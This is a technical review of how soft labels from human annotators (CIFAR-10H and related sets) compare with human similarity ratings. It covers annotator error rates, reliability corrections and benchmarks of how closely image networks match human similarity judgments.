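The resulting labels resemble those from CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two sets' entropies, and needed only about an eighth as many people. But they took about twice as much total time per image, 192 seconds for six annotators compared with 92 for 51 voters, because an annotator typically spent 32 seconds on an image and a voter about 1.8.

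For CIFAR-10T, 1,759 people saw images with their class names and rated how typical each image was of its class. Sucholutsky and colleagues treated this rating as the probability of the named class, which is questionable because an image can be atypical of its class and still clearly belong to it, as with a photo of a hairless cat.

The comparison uses 49,500 similarity ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, five for each pair of images within each of the two sets of ambiguous images described earlier. Raters saw no class names and earned $12 an hour. At about 80 ratings per person, the task needed roughly 620 people. Nobody compared an image from one set with an image from the other, so the ratings form two separate matrices.

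### From labels to similarities without a network

In the main test, which involves no classifier, Sucholutsky and colleagues extracted all the triplet constraints from each set of labels and used generalized non-metric multidimensional scaling (GNMDS) to find positions that fit them. Like Shepard's program, GNMDS relies only on the order of distances, but it can work from any collection of comparisons, without a similarity value for every pair.

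*Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) explains the step that makes the problem manageable. Instead of searching for the positions directly, the computer searches for the Gram matrix $G$, a table of the inner products between all pairs of points. Squared distances are simple sums of its entries:

$$d^2(x, y) = G_{xx} + G_{yy} - 2G_{xy}$$

Suppose a label implies that image $x$ is closer to the cat centre $c$ than to the dog centre $g$. Since $G_{xx}$ appears in both distances, it cancels, and the constraint becomes

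$$G_{cc} - 2G_{xc} < G_{gg} - 2G_{xg}$$

This is a linear inequality, which computers handle well. $G$ must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that some set of positions with real coordinates could produce it. If the constraints contradict one another, the program allows violations but keeps them small. The entries of $G$ for pairs of images are the similarities that the labels imply. The score is their rank correlation with the human ratings.

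Leaving out the network separates the information in the labels from what a classifier could learn from the pixels. It also limits how well hard labels can score. All images labeled "cat" have the same constraints, which give GNMDS no basis for placing one cat differently from another.

### Rising and then falling with softness

The correlation with people's ratings generally rose as the labels became softer, up to what Sucholutsky and colleagues call a "sweet spot", and then fell. They measured softness by the entropy of the labels and by how much the probability of the top class varied between images. Smoothing the hard labels did not help.

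A smoothed label still puts the same class first and leaves the other nine tied, so it yields the same triplet constraints as the hard label. Uniform smoothing therefore could not have improved the embedding. The two versions of CIFAR-10S also share one score, because the rated images all belong to the 1,000 that Collins and colleagues had annotated. The rise and fall in scores is therefore based on only five distinct sets of constraints: hard labels, CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-10DS, CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10T. These differ in annotators, questions and number of answers as well as softness, so the curve is weak evidence that softness itself is the cause.

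CIFAR-10T shows how a softer label can mislead. Suppose people rate a dog's typicality at 0.91 and a truck's at 0.55. Dividing the remainder equally among the other nine classes gives the dog 0.01 for "cat" and the truck 0.05. The labels then imply that the truck is closer to the cats than the dog is, whereas hard labels would make the two equally close.

Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, provide a theory that accounts for this weakness. They split the relative entropy between the true distribution $p$ and a soft label $q$ into two parts. If $y$ is the class of the hard label, then

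$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \underbrace{p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y} + (1 - p_y)\log\frac{1 - p_y}{1 - q_y}}_{\text{confidence in the top class}} + \underbrace{(1 - p_y)\, D(p_{\text{others}} \,\|\, q_{\text{others}})}_{\text{proportions among the other classes}}$$

where $p_{\text{others}}$ and $q_{\text{others}}$ are the probabilities of the remaining classes, scaled to a total of 1. Typicality can improve only the confidence term.

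The doubtful animal from earlier, with 0.56 for cat, 0.42 for dog and 0.02 for deer, shows how much the other classes matter. A label that gives cat the correct 0.56 but spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes is 1.28 bits from the truth. A label with 0.90 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and deer is far too confident but only 0.88 bits away.

Sugiyama and Uchida tested this idea on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, with artificial label distributions taken from a neural network. Giving 10% of the probability to the one or two most likely alternatives produced more accurate classifiers than spreading 10% evenly over all classes. For images, two alternatives generally worked better than one. This supports asking annotators for the most likely alternatives, as CIFAR-10S does, although the simulation left out the errors that human annotators make.

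### Classifiers trained on the labels

A network can also learn from the pixels, so it can distinguish two cats with the same hard label. Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore repeated the similarity test with trained classifiers. They trained five kinds of network on each set of labels, took the rated images' embeddings from the second-to-last layer, and correlated the cosine similarities between embeddings with people's ratings. They kept only the best of several random starts, so these correlations don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

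The classifiers' predictions generally followed the same pattern as the GNMDS scores. Sucholutsky and colleagues tested each classifier on held-out labels of every kind, using cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label. Training on labels of medium softness usually gave the best results, except when testing on CIFAR-10DS, where softer training labels were better. This pattern could arise even if all the labels implied the same similarities, because cross-entropy penalises both too much and too little confidence, and training labels of medium softness are never very far from the test labels.

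The theory predicts that soft labels help most when there are few images. To test this, they trained classifiers on 80 or 8 images per class and again measured cross-entropy (lower is better).

| Training labels | 80 per class | 8 per class |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10H** | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| **CIFAR-10S+hard** | 1.68 | 2.15 |
| **CIFAR-10S+dense** | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| **CIFAR-10DS** | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| **Smoothing, high** | 1.71 | 2.13 |
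| **Smoothing, low** | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| **Hard labels** | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| **CIFAR-10T** | 2.10 | 2.25 |

Every kind of soft label except CIFAR-10T beats hard labels. But a classifier that gave each class 10% every time would score 2.30, so with 8 images per class none of these classifiers had learned much. Strong smoothing, which needs no extra data collection, is almost as good as the best human labels. Most of the gain in this table could therefore come from discouraging overconfidence, which would improve the predictions without any information about which animals look alike.

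### Photographs from other collections

Sucholutsky and colleagues also tested the classifiers on image collections that were less and less like CIFAR-10. Medium softness was again best on similar images, such as CIFAR-10's own training set. On less similar collections, the advantage of soft over hard labels grew, and CIFAR-10DS did relatively better. The least similar was ImageNet-Far, where "deer" includes ibex and gazelles.

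This agrees with the experiments that introduced CIFAR-10H. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* reports that training on CIFAR-10H's soft labels instead of hard ones raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's training set and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. It also reports that classifiers trained on the average soft label for each class predicted human votes less well than those trained on a separate soft label for each image, so differences between images of the same class mattered.

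Sucholutsky and colleagues also varied the softness of the labels while keeping the annotators largely the same. They filled in the 9,000 images missing from CIFAR-10S with labels from CIFAR-10DS, keeping either the top two, three or four slider values or all ten. The table gives the cross-entropy on three collections, including CINIC-10, which contains ImageNet photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

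| Slider values kept | CIFAR-10 training set | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.46 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| **3** | 0.48 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| **4** | 0.49 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| **10** | 0.76 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Keeping a third and fourth class helps on the distant collections but slightly hurts on similar images. Keeping all ten is worse everywhere. This is better evidence that an intermediate amount of label detail works best than the comparison between label sets, because the slider values come from the same people. It still doesn't show that the lowest values misrepresent similarity, because including them also makes the classifier less confident, which raises the loss whenever the classifier is right.

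### Two explanations for the fall

Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest two reasons why the softest labels do worse. One is that annotators make more errors when they have to supply more numbers. Few people have an opinion on whether "ship" deserves 0.03 or 0.05 for a photograph of a cat, but averaging their slider settings still produces a ranking, and GNMDS treats it like any other. However, the error rates are estimated from the same similarity ratings, so the estimates are not independent of the correlation they are supposed to explain.

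The other explanation is what Sucholutsky and colleagues call a resonance effect, in which networks learn best from labels about as soft as the predictions they tend to make anyway. In support of this, they found that classifiers trained on either version of CIFAR-10S made predictions whose entropy closely matched that of the labels. Resonance might explain why these classifiers did well, but not why the GNMDS scores fell, because those scores involve no network. Annotator error and the other differences between the label sets are therefore more plausible explanations for the fall.

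### Softer labels or corrected ones?

Collecting new annotations can also correct wrong labels. CIFAR-10H's advantage over the hard labels could partly be due to such corrections, because it comes from new votes, while the hard labels in the comparison came with CIFAR-10.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They had 480 people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six people per image. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images and labels come from neural networks. They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the majority choice from the new answers, and on the full soft labels. The table shows the accuracy of one of these networks, LeNet, on the new majority labels.

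| Test images | Original labels | New majority labels | New soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, annotators agreed** | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| **MNIST, annotators disagreed** | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| **Ambiguous-MNIST, annotators agreed** | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| **Ambiguous-MNIST, annotators disagreed** | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

On MNIST, where the new answers changed only about 3% of the labels, all of the gain came from using soft labels. On Ambiguous-MNIST, the new answers changed about a third of the labels, and most of the gain on images where people agreed came from correcting labels. CIFAR-10 is probably more like MNIST, since CIFAR-10H voters mostly agreed with its labels. But the ambiguous images in a similarity test are the most likely to have their labels changed. A comparison of label sources should therefore include the majority-vote version of each soft label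 set, which requires no extra labeling.

Uniform smoothing is another easy control. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested it on text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had answers from 100 people. At its best setting, smoothing achieved more than half of the reduction in relative entropy that soft labels did. It did not make the model's uncertainty match people's disagreement any better. The correlation between the model's entropy and people's was 0.49 with hard labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where smoothing lowered the loss on small datasets but could not improve the implied similarities.

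Kohli also found that the number of annotators needed depends on the measure. About ten per item gave most of the improvement in relative entropy, but the entropy correlation needed 20 to 50 because it depends more on the less popular answers. Similarity probably also needs more annotators, since the minority votes for "dog" distinguish an ambiguous cat image from a clear one.

A classifier's predictions can improve without its embeddings improving. Singh and colleagues also found that soft labels brought predictions closer to human votes, but they trained only a small classifier on top of fixed embeddings from a pretrained network. Similarities computed from those embeddings would be the same with either kind of label.

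### Soft labels or one vote at a time?

A researcher with 51 votes for an image can also train on them without turning them into a soft label. Each time the image comes up in training, the network receives one of the votes as a hard label. If the votes follow the distribution $p$ and the network predicts $q$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q_y\right] = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

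which is exactly the loss for the soft label. The two methods therefore have the same goal, but the sampled votes add randomness to each training step.

In the experiments behind CIFAR-10H, this worked about as well as soft labels, and sometimes slightly better. Collins and colleagues also got better results by showing the network one annotator's soft label at a time instead of the average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared the methods systematically on CIFAR-10H in *Same Target, Different Basins*. With all the votes, the cross-entropy was 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for sampled votes, a difference easily explained by chance. It was 0.728 for majority labels and 0.626 for label smoothing. When they shuffled the vote distributions between images, accuracy fell to 12%, barely above guessing.

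Sampling seemed to do better than soft labels when there were fewer votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and tried three ways of presenting them one at a time. All 12 combinations scored higher than soft labels, typically by about 0.03. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance evidently affects these scores.

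Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also compared embeddings, which are more directly relevant to a similarity test. They measured how closely the second-to-last layers of separately trained networks agreed on the relations between images, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. Networks trained on sampled votes scored 0.920, compared with 0.887 for those trained on soft labels. If this holds for other networks, researchers who train on sampled votes will need fewer copies of each classifier to measure its agreement with people with the same precision.

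## When label sources have different annotator error rates

A set of labels can match people's similarity judgments poorly because its annotators relate the images to one another differently or because they make more mistakes. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove differences in how annotators relate the images.

With few answers, noise can reverse the ranking of two label sources. Suppose that with unlimited annotators, source A would answer 95% of triplet questions correctly, meaning as people's true average similarities would, and source B would answer 85% correctly. But A has few annotators, and random errors flip 20% of its answers, compared with 5% of B's. Errors in the human ratings also flip 15% of the answers they imply. All these errors are independent.

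| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with unlimited annotators** | 95% | 85% |
| **Answers that random errors flip** | 20% | 5% |
| **Correct in practice** | 77% | 81.5% |
| **Agreement with the noisy ratings** | 68.9% | 72.1% |

B wins by about three points, although A's annotators see the images much more as the raters do.

### Why error rates differ

Some groups of participants make more mistakes than others. In *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) asked students in a laboratory and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to do the same triplet task with 100 distorted versions of one landscape photograph. An embedding fitted to some of a person's answers predicted the rest about five percentage points less accurately for the online workers than for the students. The gap would probably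 have been wider if the researchers had not excluded 7 of the 60 online sessions, in which the worker got more than 4 of 20 obvious questions wrong.

Haghiri and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to noise rather than to a difference in perception, because embeddings fitted to one person's answers predicted other people's answers almost as well as that person's own, and the two groups' embeddings looked much alike.

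Even the laboratory participants were not very consistent. Three of them answered the same 2,000 questions on three different days, and each person's answers matched that person's majority answer 89% to 91% of the time. These rates overstate their consistency, because two of the three answers match the majority even when they split. The rates imply that the three answers split on 28% to 33% of the questions, and that a person's answers on two different days differed 18% to 22% of the time.

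The interface can also affect annotator error. Pavlovic and colleagues chose separate "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers for every digit because people are poor at expressing confidence as a number. They rejected a tick-all-that-apply list because people tend to tick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. Numerical similarity scores can also be unreliable. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) reports "very high variance" when crowd workers scored the similarity of two items from 1 to 10.

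The interface also affects how many pairs of classes a label ranks. If all the voters in CIFAR-10H call an image a cat, the other nine classes tie at zero. Average slider settings rarely tie, so a CIFAR-10DS label for the same image also ranks the classes that nobody would seriously propose. Equally careful annotators can therefore produce a higher error rate with sliders than with votes.

The number of answers per image matters most when people are nearly split between two labels. Suppose that in a large population 50% of people would call an animal a cat, 40% a dog and 10% something else. In a sample of 51 votes, dog would rank above cat about 22% of the time, counting a tie as half an error. With six votes, this rises to about 40%. CIFAR-10S has about six annotators per image, but they give probabilities, which should make its labels more reliable than six votes, though it is unclear by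 how much.

### What the estimated error rate measures

Sucholutsky and colleagues estimated an error rate for each of their label sets. They counted how many of the triplet answers implied by the label embedding (the positions that best fit the labels) contradicted the answers implied by people's average ratings. Some of the errors are in the ratings, so this rate does not measure the labels' errors alone.

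If the labels are wrong with probability $e_s$ and the ratings with probability $e_h$, independently of each other, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$m = e_s(1 - e_h) + e_h(1 - e_s) = e_s + e_h - 2e_s e_h$$

With $e_h = 0.15$, a label source with a true error rate of 5% shows a mismatch of 18.5%, and one with a true rate of 20% shows 29%. The second source makes four times as many errors but appears to make only about 1.6 times as many. Even perfect labels would show a mismatch of 15%.

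A researcher who knows $e_h$ can solve the formula for $e_s$, but the result combines random errors with real differences in structure. The estimates are 23% for source A and 18.5% for source B. Random errors flip only 5% of B's answers, but B's estimate is much higher because it also includes B's differences in structure.

Sucholutsky and colleagues also plotted the estimated error rates against the rank correlations between label embeddings and ratings, and found the linear relationship their theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because both measures come from the same two similarity matrices. Triplet agreement covers a subset of the comparisons behind Kendall's tau, and tau and Spearman's rho usually rise together. The table shows what to expect if both sets of similarities are normally distributed and triplet comparisons agree as often as other comparisons.

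| Spearman's rho | Expected mismatch |
|---|---|
| **0.10** | 46.8% |
| **0.29** | 40.3% |
| **0.48** | 33.3% |
| **0.68** | 25.3% |

These points lie almost on a straight line, although the calculation makes no assumption about annotators' errors. Labels with no random error but the wrong structure would fall on the same line. Testing the theory would require error rates measured without using the similarity ratings.

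Taking the answers from an embedding adds a further distortion. Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019) measured its size in *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings*, using a task with known correct answers. Online workers saw three shades of green and chose which of two was closer to the third. The shades came from two videos, and Mundnich and colleagues fitted an embedding to the answers for each video.

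| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers that were actually wrong** | 12.2% | 17.9% |
| **Answers that contradicted the embedding** | 16.1% | 12.9% |

The workers made fewer errors on video A, but judging by the embeddings, they made more. An embedding can fit wrong answers, which hides errors, or misplace items, which makes correct answers look wrong. Sucholutsky and colleagues compared their embeddings with separate ratings rather than with the answers used to fit them, so the size of the distortion may differ. But their estimates still depend on how well the scaling method turned the labels into positions.

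There is a reasonable case for using the estimate anyway. Sucholutsky and colleagues advise researchers to run a small pilot study with each kind of label, calculate error rates and costs, and choose the kind with the best trade-off. The mismatch is easy to compute and does not require repeated labels. If the errors are independent, noise in the ratings shrinks the gaps between sources but does not change their order. A researcher who only wants the labels that best reproduce human similarity for a fixed number of answers may not care why a triplet is wrong.

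The distinction matters when deciding whether to pay for more answers, because extra annotators would improve source A a great deal and source B very little. It also matters when drawing conclusions about how the annotators see the images.

### Wrong answers cost more than missing ones

To allow for noise, Sucholutsky and colleagues multiply the number of triplet constraints $T$ by the share that is correct, which gives $(1-e)T$. This would be the right discount if the wrong constraints were removed from the data. But they are still there, and a researcher who has 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, doesn't know which 80 to use.

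Information theory has a standard measure of this difference. The capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information it can reliably carry. When a channel loses each yes-or-no answer with probability $e$, its capacity is $1-e$ bits per answer. When it flips each answer with probability $e$, the capacity is

$$C = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where $H(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. At $e = 0.5$ the answers are coin tosses and the capacity is zero.

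For 100 images and ten classes, soft labels give 54,000 constraints and hard labels give 9,900. Applying the capacity formula to these counts changes the comparison considerably, though Sucholutsky and colleagues do not do this.

| Error rate of the soft labels | $(1-e)T$ | $(1-H(e))\,T$ |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| **5%** | 51,300 | 38,500 |
| **10%** | 48,600 | 28,700 |
| **20%** | 43,200 | 15,000 |
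| **25%** | 40,500 | 10,200 |
| **30%** | 37,800 | 6,400 |
| **50%** | 27,000 | 0 |

Soft labels lose their advantage over error-free hard labels at an error rate of about 25% when the two are compared by capacity. Under Sucholutsky and colleagues' formula, they never lose it, because even answers chosen by coin toss would count as 27,000 constraints. A pilot study that used this formula would therefore favour soft labels however high their error rate, unless the extra cost ruled them out.

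The 25% break-even point is only a rough guide. Hard labels contain errors too, and if 5% of their constraints were wrong, the break-even point would rise to about 29%. The capacity calculation also assumes that the answers are independent and that the researcher recovers the information by the best possible method. Constraints from labels overlap heavily, so correct ones can sometimes outweigh wrong ones, but one badly set slider can make many constraints wrong at once.

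### Errors cluster in near-ties

Using a single error rate assumes that every triplet question is equally hard. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019) describes a common model in psychology that instead assumes people compare two differences and random noise disturbs the comparison. People answer wrongly when the noise outweighs the gap between the two differences, which happens mostly when the gap is small.

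The shades of green fit this pattern. For the three workers who answered most often on each video, Mundnich and colleagues found that the probability of an error was close to

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{20\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two squared distances, and shades range from 0 to 1. The formula gives an error rate of 27% for a gap of 0.05, 12% for 0.10 and less than 1% for 0.25.

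Annotator error patterns can differ between datasets. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* describes an experiment in which three crowd workers per question judged which of two pairs was more alike. For Caltech images, the majority was almost never wrong once one distance was more than 1.45 times the other, but for Amazon data, errors remained common at all distances. *Near-Optimal Comparison Based Clustering* (2020) accordingly models both workers who flip answers at random and noise in the similarities themselves.

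If errors are concentrated in close comparisons, a source's error rate depends on the questions as well as the annotators. The same annotators will seem less accurate on ambiguous animals than on a mixture of clear cats and trucks. Error rates are therefore not comparable across different image sets, or across label sets with different numbers of close comparisons.

Clustering also makes the mismatch formula inaccurate, because labels and ratings tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose labels and ratings have no errors on the easy half of the questions and a 30% error rate each on the hard half. Both have an average error rate of 15%, so the formula predicts a mismatch of 25.5%. The actual mismatch is 42% on the hard half and zero on the easy half, or 21% overall. A researcher who used the 21% mismatch and the ratings' 15% error rate to solve for the labels' error rate would get 8.6%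 instead of 15%.

### When labels and ratings come from the same people

Labels and ratings can also share errors because they come from the same pool of participants. Sucholutsky and colleagues collected CIFAR-10DS and the similarity ratings on Mechanical Turk with the same software, pay and entry requirement (2,000 completed tasks). People in one pool may share habits, such as judging a tiny, blurry picture by its background.

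Suppose labels and ratings each have an error rate of 15%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2.25% of the questions. If habits shared by the annotators raise this to 5%, the rate at which labels and ratings disagree falls from 25.5% to 20%, and an estimate that assumes independence puts the labels' error rate at about 7%. Equally accurate labels from another pool of annotators, with errors independent of the ratings, would look about twice as noisy.

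In the CIFAR-10 comparison, this bias would have favoured CIFAR-10DS, which Sucholutsky and colleagues call "the most noisy" of their label sets. A shared pool therefore cannot explain why very soft labels did worse, and may even have hidden part of the decline.

The digit experiment by Pavlovic and colleagues shows that a result can depend strongly on the source of the test labels. Neural networks produced the original labels for Ambiguous-MNIST, and people produced the new ones. The table gives LeNet's accuracy on images that the new annotators disagreed about.

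| Training labels | Tested on original labels | Tested on new majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| **New majority** | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| **New soft** | 59.4% | 65.1% |

Each label source does best on its own test. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the networks' labels do not reflect how people see the digits, which is plausible because the annotators changed about a third of them. But the new labels also had an advantage on the new test, because the same group of people annotated the training and test images with the same interface. Ratings for a similarity benchmark should come from people who supplied none of the labels, so that the benchmark doesn't favour any label source. If that isn't possible, the researcher can collect ratings from two pools of annotators and check whether each label source does better on ratings from its own pool.

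### Fewer mistakes or more detail?

Pavlovic and colleagues also trained on majority choices, to separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of softening them. The corrections made almost no difference to accuracy on MNIST. The results differ for relative entropy (lower is better), as the table shows for LeNet.

| Test images | Original labels | New majority labels | New soft labels |
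|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, annotators agreed** | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **MNIST, annotators disagreed** | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| **Ambiguous-MNIST, annotators agreed** | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| **Ambiguous-MNIST, annotators disagreed** | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Corrections accounted for about 36% of the improvement on MNIST and 62% on Ambiguous-MNIST where the annotators disagreed. Softness added almost nothing where they agreed. Comparing only the original and soft labels would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of softness.

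Training on soft labels also helped the networks be less confident on the images that people were unsure about. Across MNIST images, the rank correlation between LeNet's confidence and the share of unsure annotators was –0.70 after training on soft labels and –0.47 after training on majority labels.

The separation is imperfect because the majority of about six answers can easily be wrong when the answers are almost evenly split. A soft label records the split instead of reducing it to one answer, so some of its advantage may come from being less sensitive to noise. The results also concern predictions, not similarities.

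### Repeating judgments within each source

Repeated measurement can separate noise from real differences between label sources. *Learning new perceptual skills* uses it in the same way to separate noise from real differences between people. If two independent groups of annotators from one source produce very different similarities, the source is noisy, and the researcher can show this without the human ratings.

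Some experiments include such repeats. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, participants judged each of 1,218 triplets four times in total, and the two options swapped places in half of the repeats. Because of the swap, a participant who habitually chose the left-hand image would not appear consistent. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, the main group of participants judged every possible triplet of 48 videos twice, so that the researchers could compare their choices with those of pilot participants.

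Repeating questions leaves less money for new ones. In simulations with 100 items, Haghiri and colleagues found that asking 2,000 triplet questions several times each and taking the majority answer predicted other answers less well than collecting the same total number of answers to different questions. With 20 items and moderate noise, repeating was slightly better. For a typical set of 100 images, it therefore makes sense to repeat only a random subset of the questions.

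Existing labels may need no new data. A researcher can randomly divide the 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H into two halves, derive similarities from each half, and count how many triplets the halves answer differently. Each half is noisier than the full set, so the result needs an adjustment like the Spearman-Brown formula. After this adjustment, let $m_s$ be the expected mismatch between two full versions of the labels, $m_h$ the same for the ratings, and $m$ the mismatch between labels and ratings. The share $d$ of triplets on which the structures truly differ then follows from

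$$1 - 2d = \frac{1 - 2m}{\sqrt{(1 - 2m_s)(1 - 2m_h)}}$$

This formula is the correction for attenuation, applied to both sides and expressed in triplets. In the opening example, $m_h$ is 25.5%, and $m_s$ is 32% for source A and 9.5% for source B. The formula gives the true values of $d$, 5% for A and 15% for B. It also handles near-ties better than the simple mismatch formula. If labels and ratings both have 30% errors on the hard half of the questions, all three mismatches are 21%, and the formula correctly gives no difference in structure.

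Even with repeat annotations, errors shared by labels and ratings still make $d$ too small. Repeats also cannot reveal a mistake that everyone in a source makes, or one that comes from how the researcher built the labels. For example, CIFAR-10T spreads the remaining probability evenly over nine classes, and it would do the same with new annotators.

### Making the sources equally reliable

A correction works less well for trained classifiers, because label noise can change what a network learns in ways that a formula cannot undo. Making the labels equally reliable before training is safer. Collecting the same number of answers for each source does not ensure this, because a slider setting and a vote are not equally noisy.

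Suppose similarities from all 51 votes per image have a reliability of 0.90, while those from another source have 0.70. By the Spearman-Brown formula, cutting the first source to 13 votes per image would lower its reliability to 0.70. The researcher can draw 13 votes per image at random, train the classifiers, and repeat this for several draws. If the first source still matches the ratings better, its advantage is unlikely to be due to lower noise. The formula is only approximate when a scaling method or a network converts the votes into similarities, so the researcher should check the reliability of the reduced labels.

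If the individual answers are not available, the researcher can add noise to the cleaner source. Source B in the opening example has a random error rate of 5%. Flipping 16.7% of its answers at random raises this to 20%, the same as source A. B's agreement with the ratings then falls from 72.1% to 64.7%, below A's 68.9%.

Flipping triplets at random is unrealistic because real errors cluster in near-ties. For soft labels based on votes, it is better to draw simulated votes from each image's label. An image labeled 0.56 cat, 0.42 dog and 0.02 deer might receive seven votes for cat and six for dog in one draw, and the reverse in another. The votes for clear images would hardly change between draws.

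Comparing label sources at equal reliability is appropriate for a question about perception. A researcher deciding which labels to buy should instead compare them at equal cost, so that the comparison counts the extra answers a cheaper source provides for the same money.

### Reporting corrected and raw scores

Corrected scores depend on the estimated reliabilities, which can be quite uncertain. Suppose labels from one source correlate with the ratings at 0.50 and have a reliability of 0.50, while another source has a correlation of 0.55 and a reliability of 0.90. With a reliability of 0.77 for the ratings, the corrected correlations are

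$$\frac{0.50}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.77}} \approx 0.81 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.77}} \approx 0.66$$

The correction reverses the order. But if the first source's reliability could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, its corrected score could range from 0.96 down to 0.71. It would still score higher, but by an unknown margin.

Underestimating reliability can also produce impossible results, such as predictions that exceed the noise ceiling. This happened in 176 of 1,012 cases in *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*. The five participants with the lowest reliability accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggests that some of the ceilings were too low. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* avoids the problem by plotting uncorrected correlations and showing the ceiling alongside them.

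For each label source, a report should give the raw score, the reliability of the labels, the reliability of the ratings, and the corrected score with its uncertainty. The bootstrap used to estimate that uncertainty has to recalculate the reliabilities in every draw, because treating them as known would make the corrected scores look too certain.

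## What the benchmarks have found about models, and whether the tests agree

Most published comparisons score networks that developers built for other purposes, rather than copies of one network trained on different labels. These comparisons show how much scores vary among real models, which helps in judging whether a new score is high or low.

### Better classifiers are not reliably more human-like

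Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no sign in THINGS that more accurate photograph classifiers judge similarity more as people do. Across all their networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099 before refitting, accounting for about 1% of the variance. After refitting, it was 0.222, accounting for about 5%.

The triplet format does not explain why better ImageNet classifiers are no better at matching human choices. The researchers also built triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose classes fall into broader groups, and used those groups to determine the correct answers. Accuracy on these triplets rose closely with ImageNet accuracy.

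Roads and Love had reached a similar conclusion with ImageNet-HSJ. Among the 12 ImageNet classifiers they tested, the more complex ones classified better but did not match people's judgments better. The two results support each other because the questions were so different. ImageNet-HSJ mostly compares near neighbours, while THINGS compares random objects.

Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared groups of networks that differed in only one. Changing the architecture greatly affected ImageNet accuracy but hardly affected odd-one-out accuracy. Changing the training objective clearly affected odd-one-out accuracy, which ranged from 45.8% to 52.8% among the ResNet-50s. The number of parameters had no effect on it. Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to tell different images apart, matched people better than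 Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which learn only from matching views of the same image, although the second group did better on ImageNet.

Training data also mattered. After refitting, the best networks were trained on either captioned images or a very large labelled collection, and all reached between 60% and 61.5%. An embedding fitted directly to people's answers, without using the images, reached 64%, and the ceiling was about 67%. The caption-trained networks performed similarly, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the gap, and that networks might need another kind of supervision.

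These averages hide differences between categories of object. When people had grouped two objects as vehicles, networks trained with a cosine objective did best among models that had not been refitted, and caption-trained networks were among the worst. For one group of animal triplets, networks trained on ImageNet were the worst and caption-trained ones did well. A network's overall THINGS score is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a set of cats and dogs.

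### Training on human judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried the extra supervision. Human answers are expensive, so their method, AligNet, uses a small number of them to produce a large number of artificial ones:

1. Refit a large pretrained network, the teacher, to the THINGS answers with a linear map, so that it imitates both people's choices and their uncertainty.
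2. Run ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sort them into clusters. Use the clusters to draw triplets in which two images are usually more closely related than the third.
3. Have the teacher give each triplet a soft label, based on the distances between its embeddings.
4. Fine-tune other networks, the students, until their own similarities produce nearly the same probabilities.

The teacher reached 61.7% on THINGS test data, where the ceiling is 66.7%. This score is about 85% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, but barely above the 61.5% that the earlier refitted networks reached. The students' scores changed more, rising by 21% to 74% of their original values.

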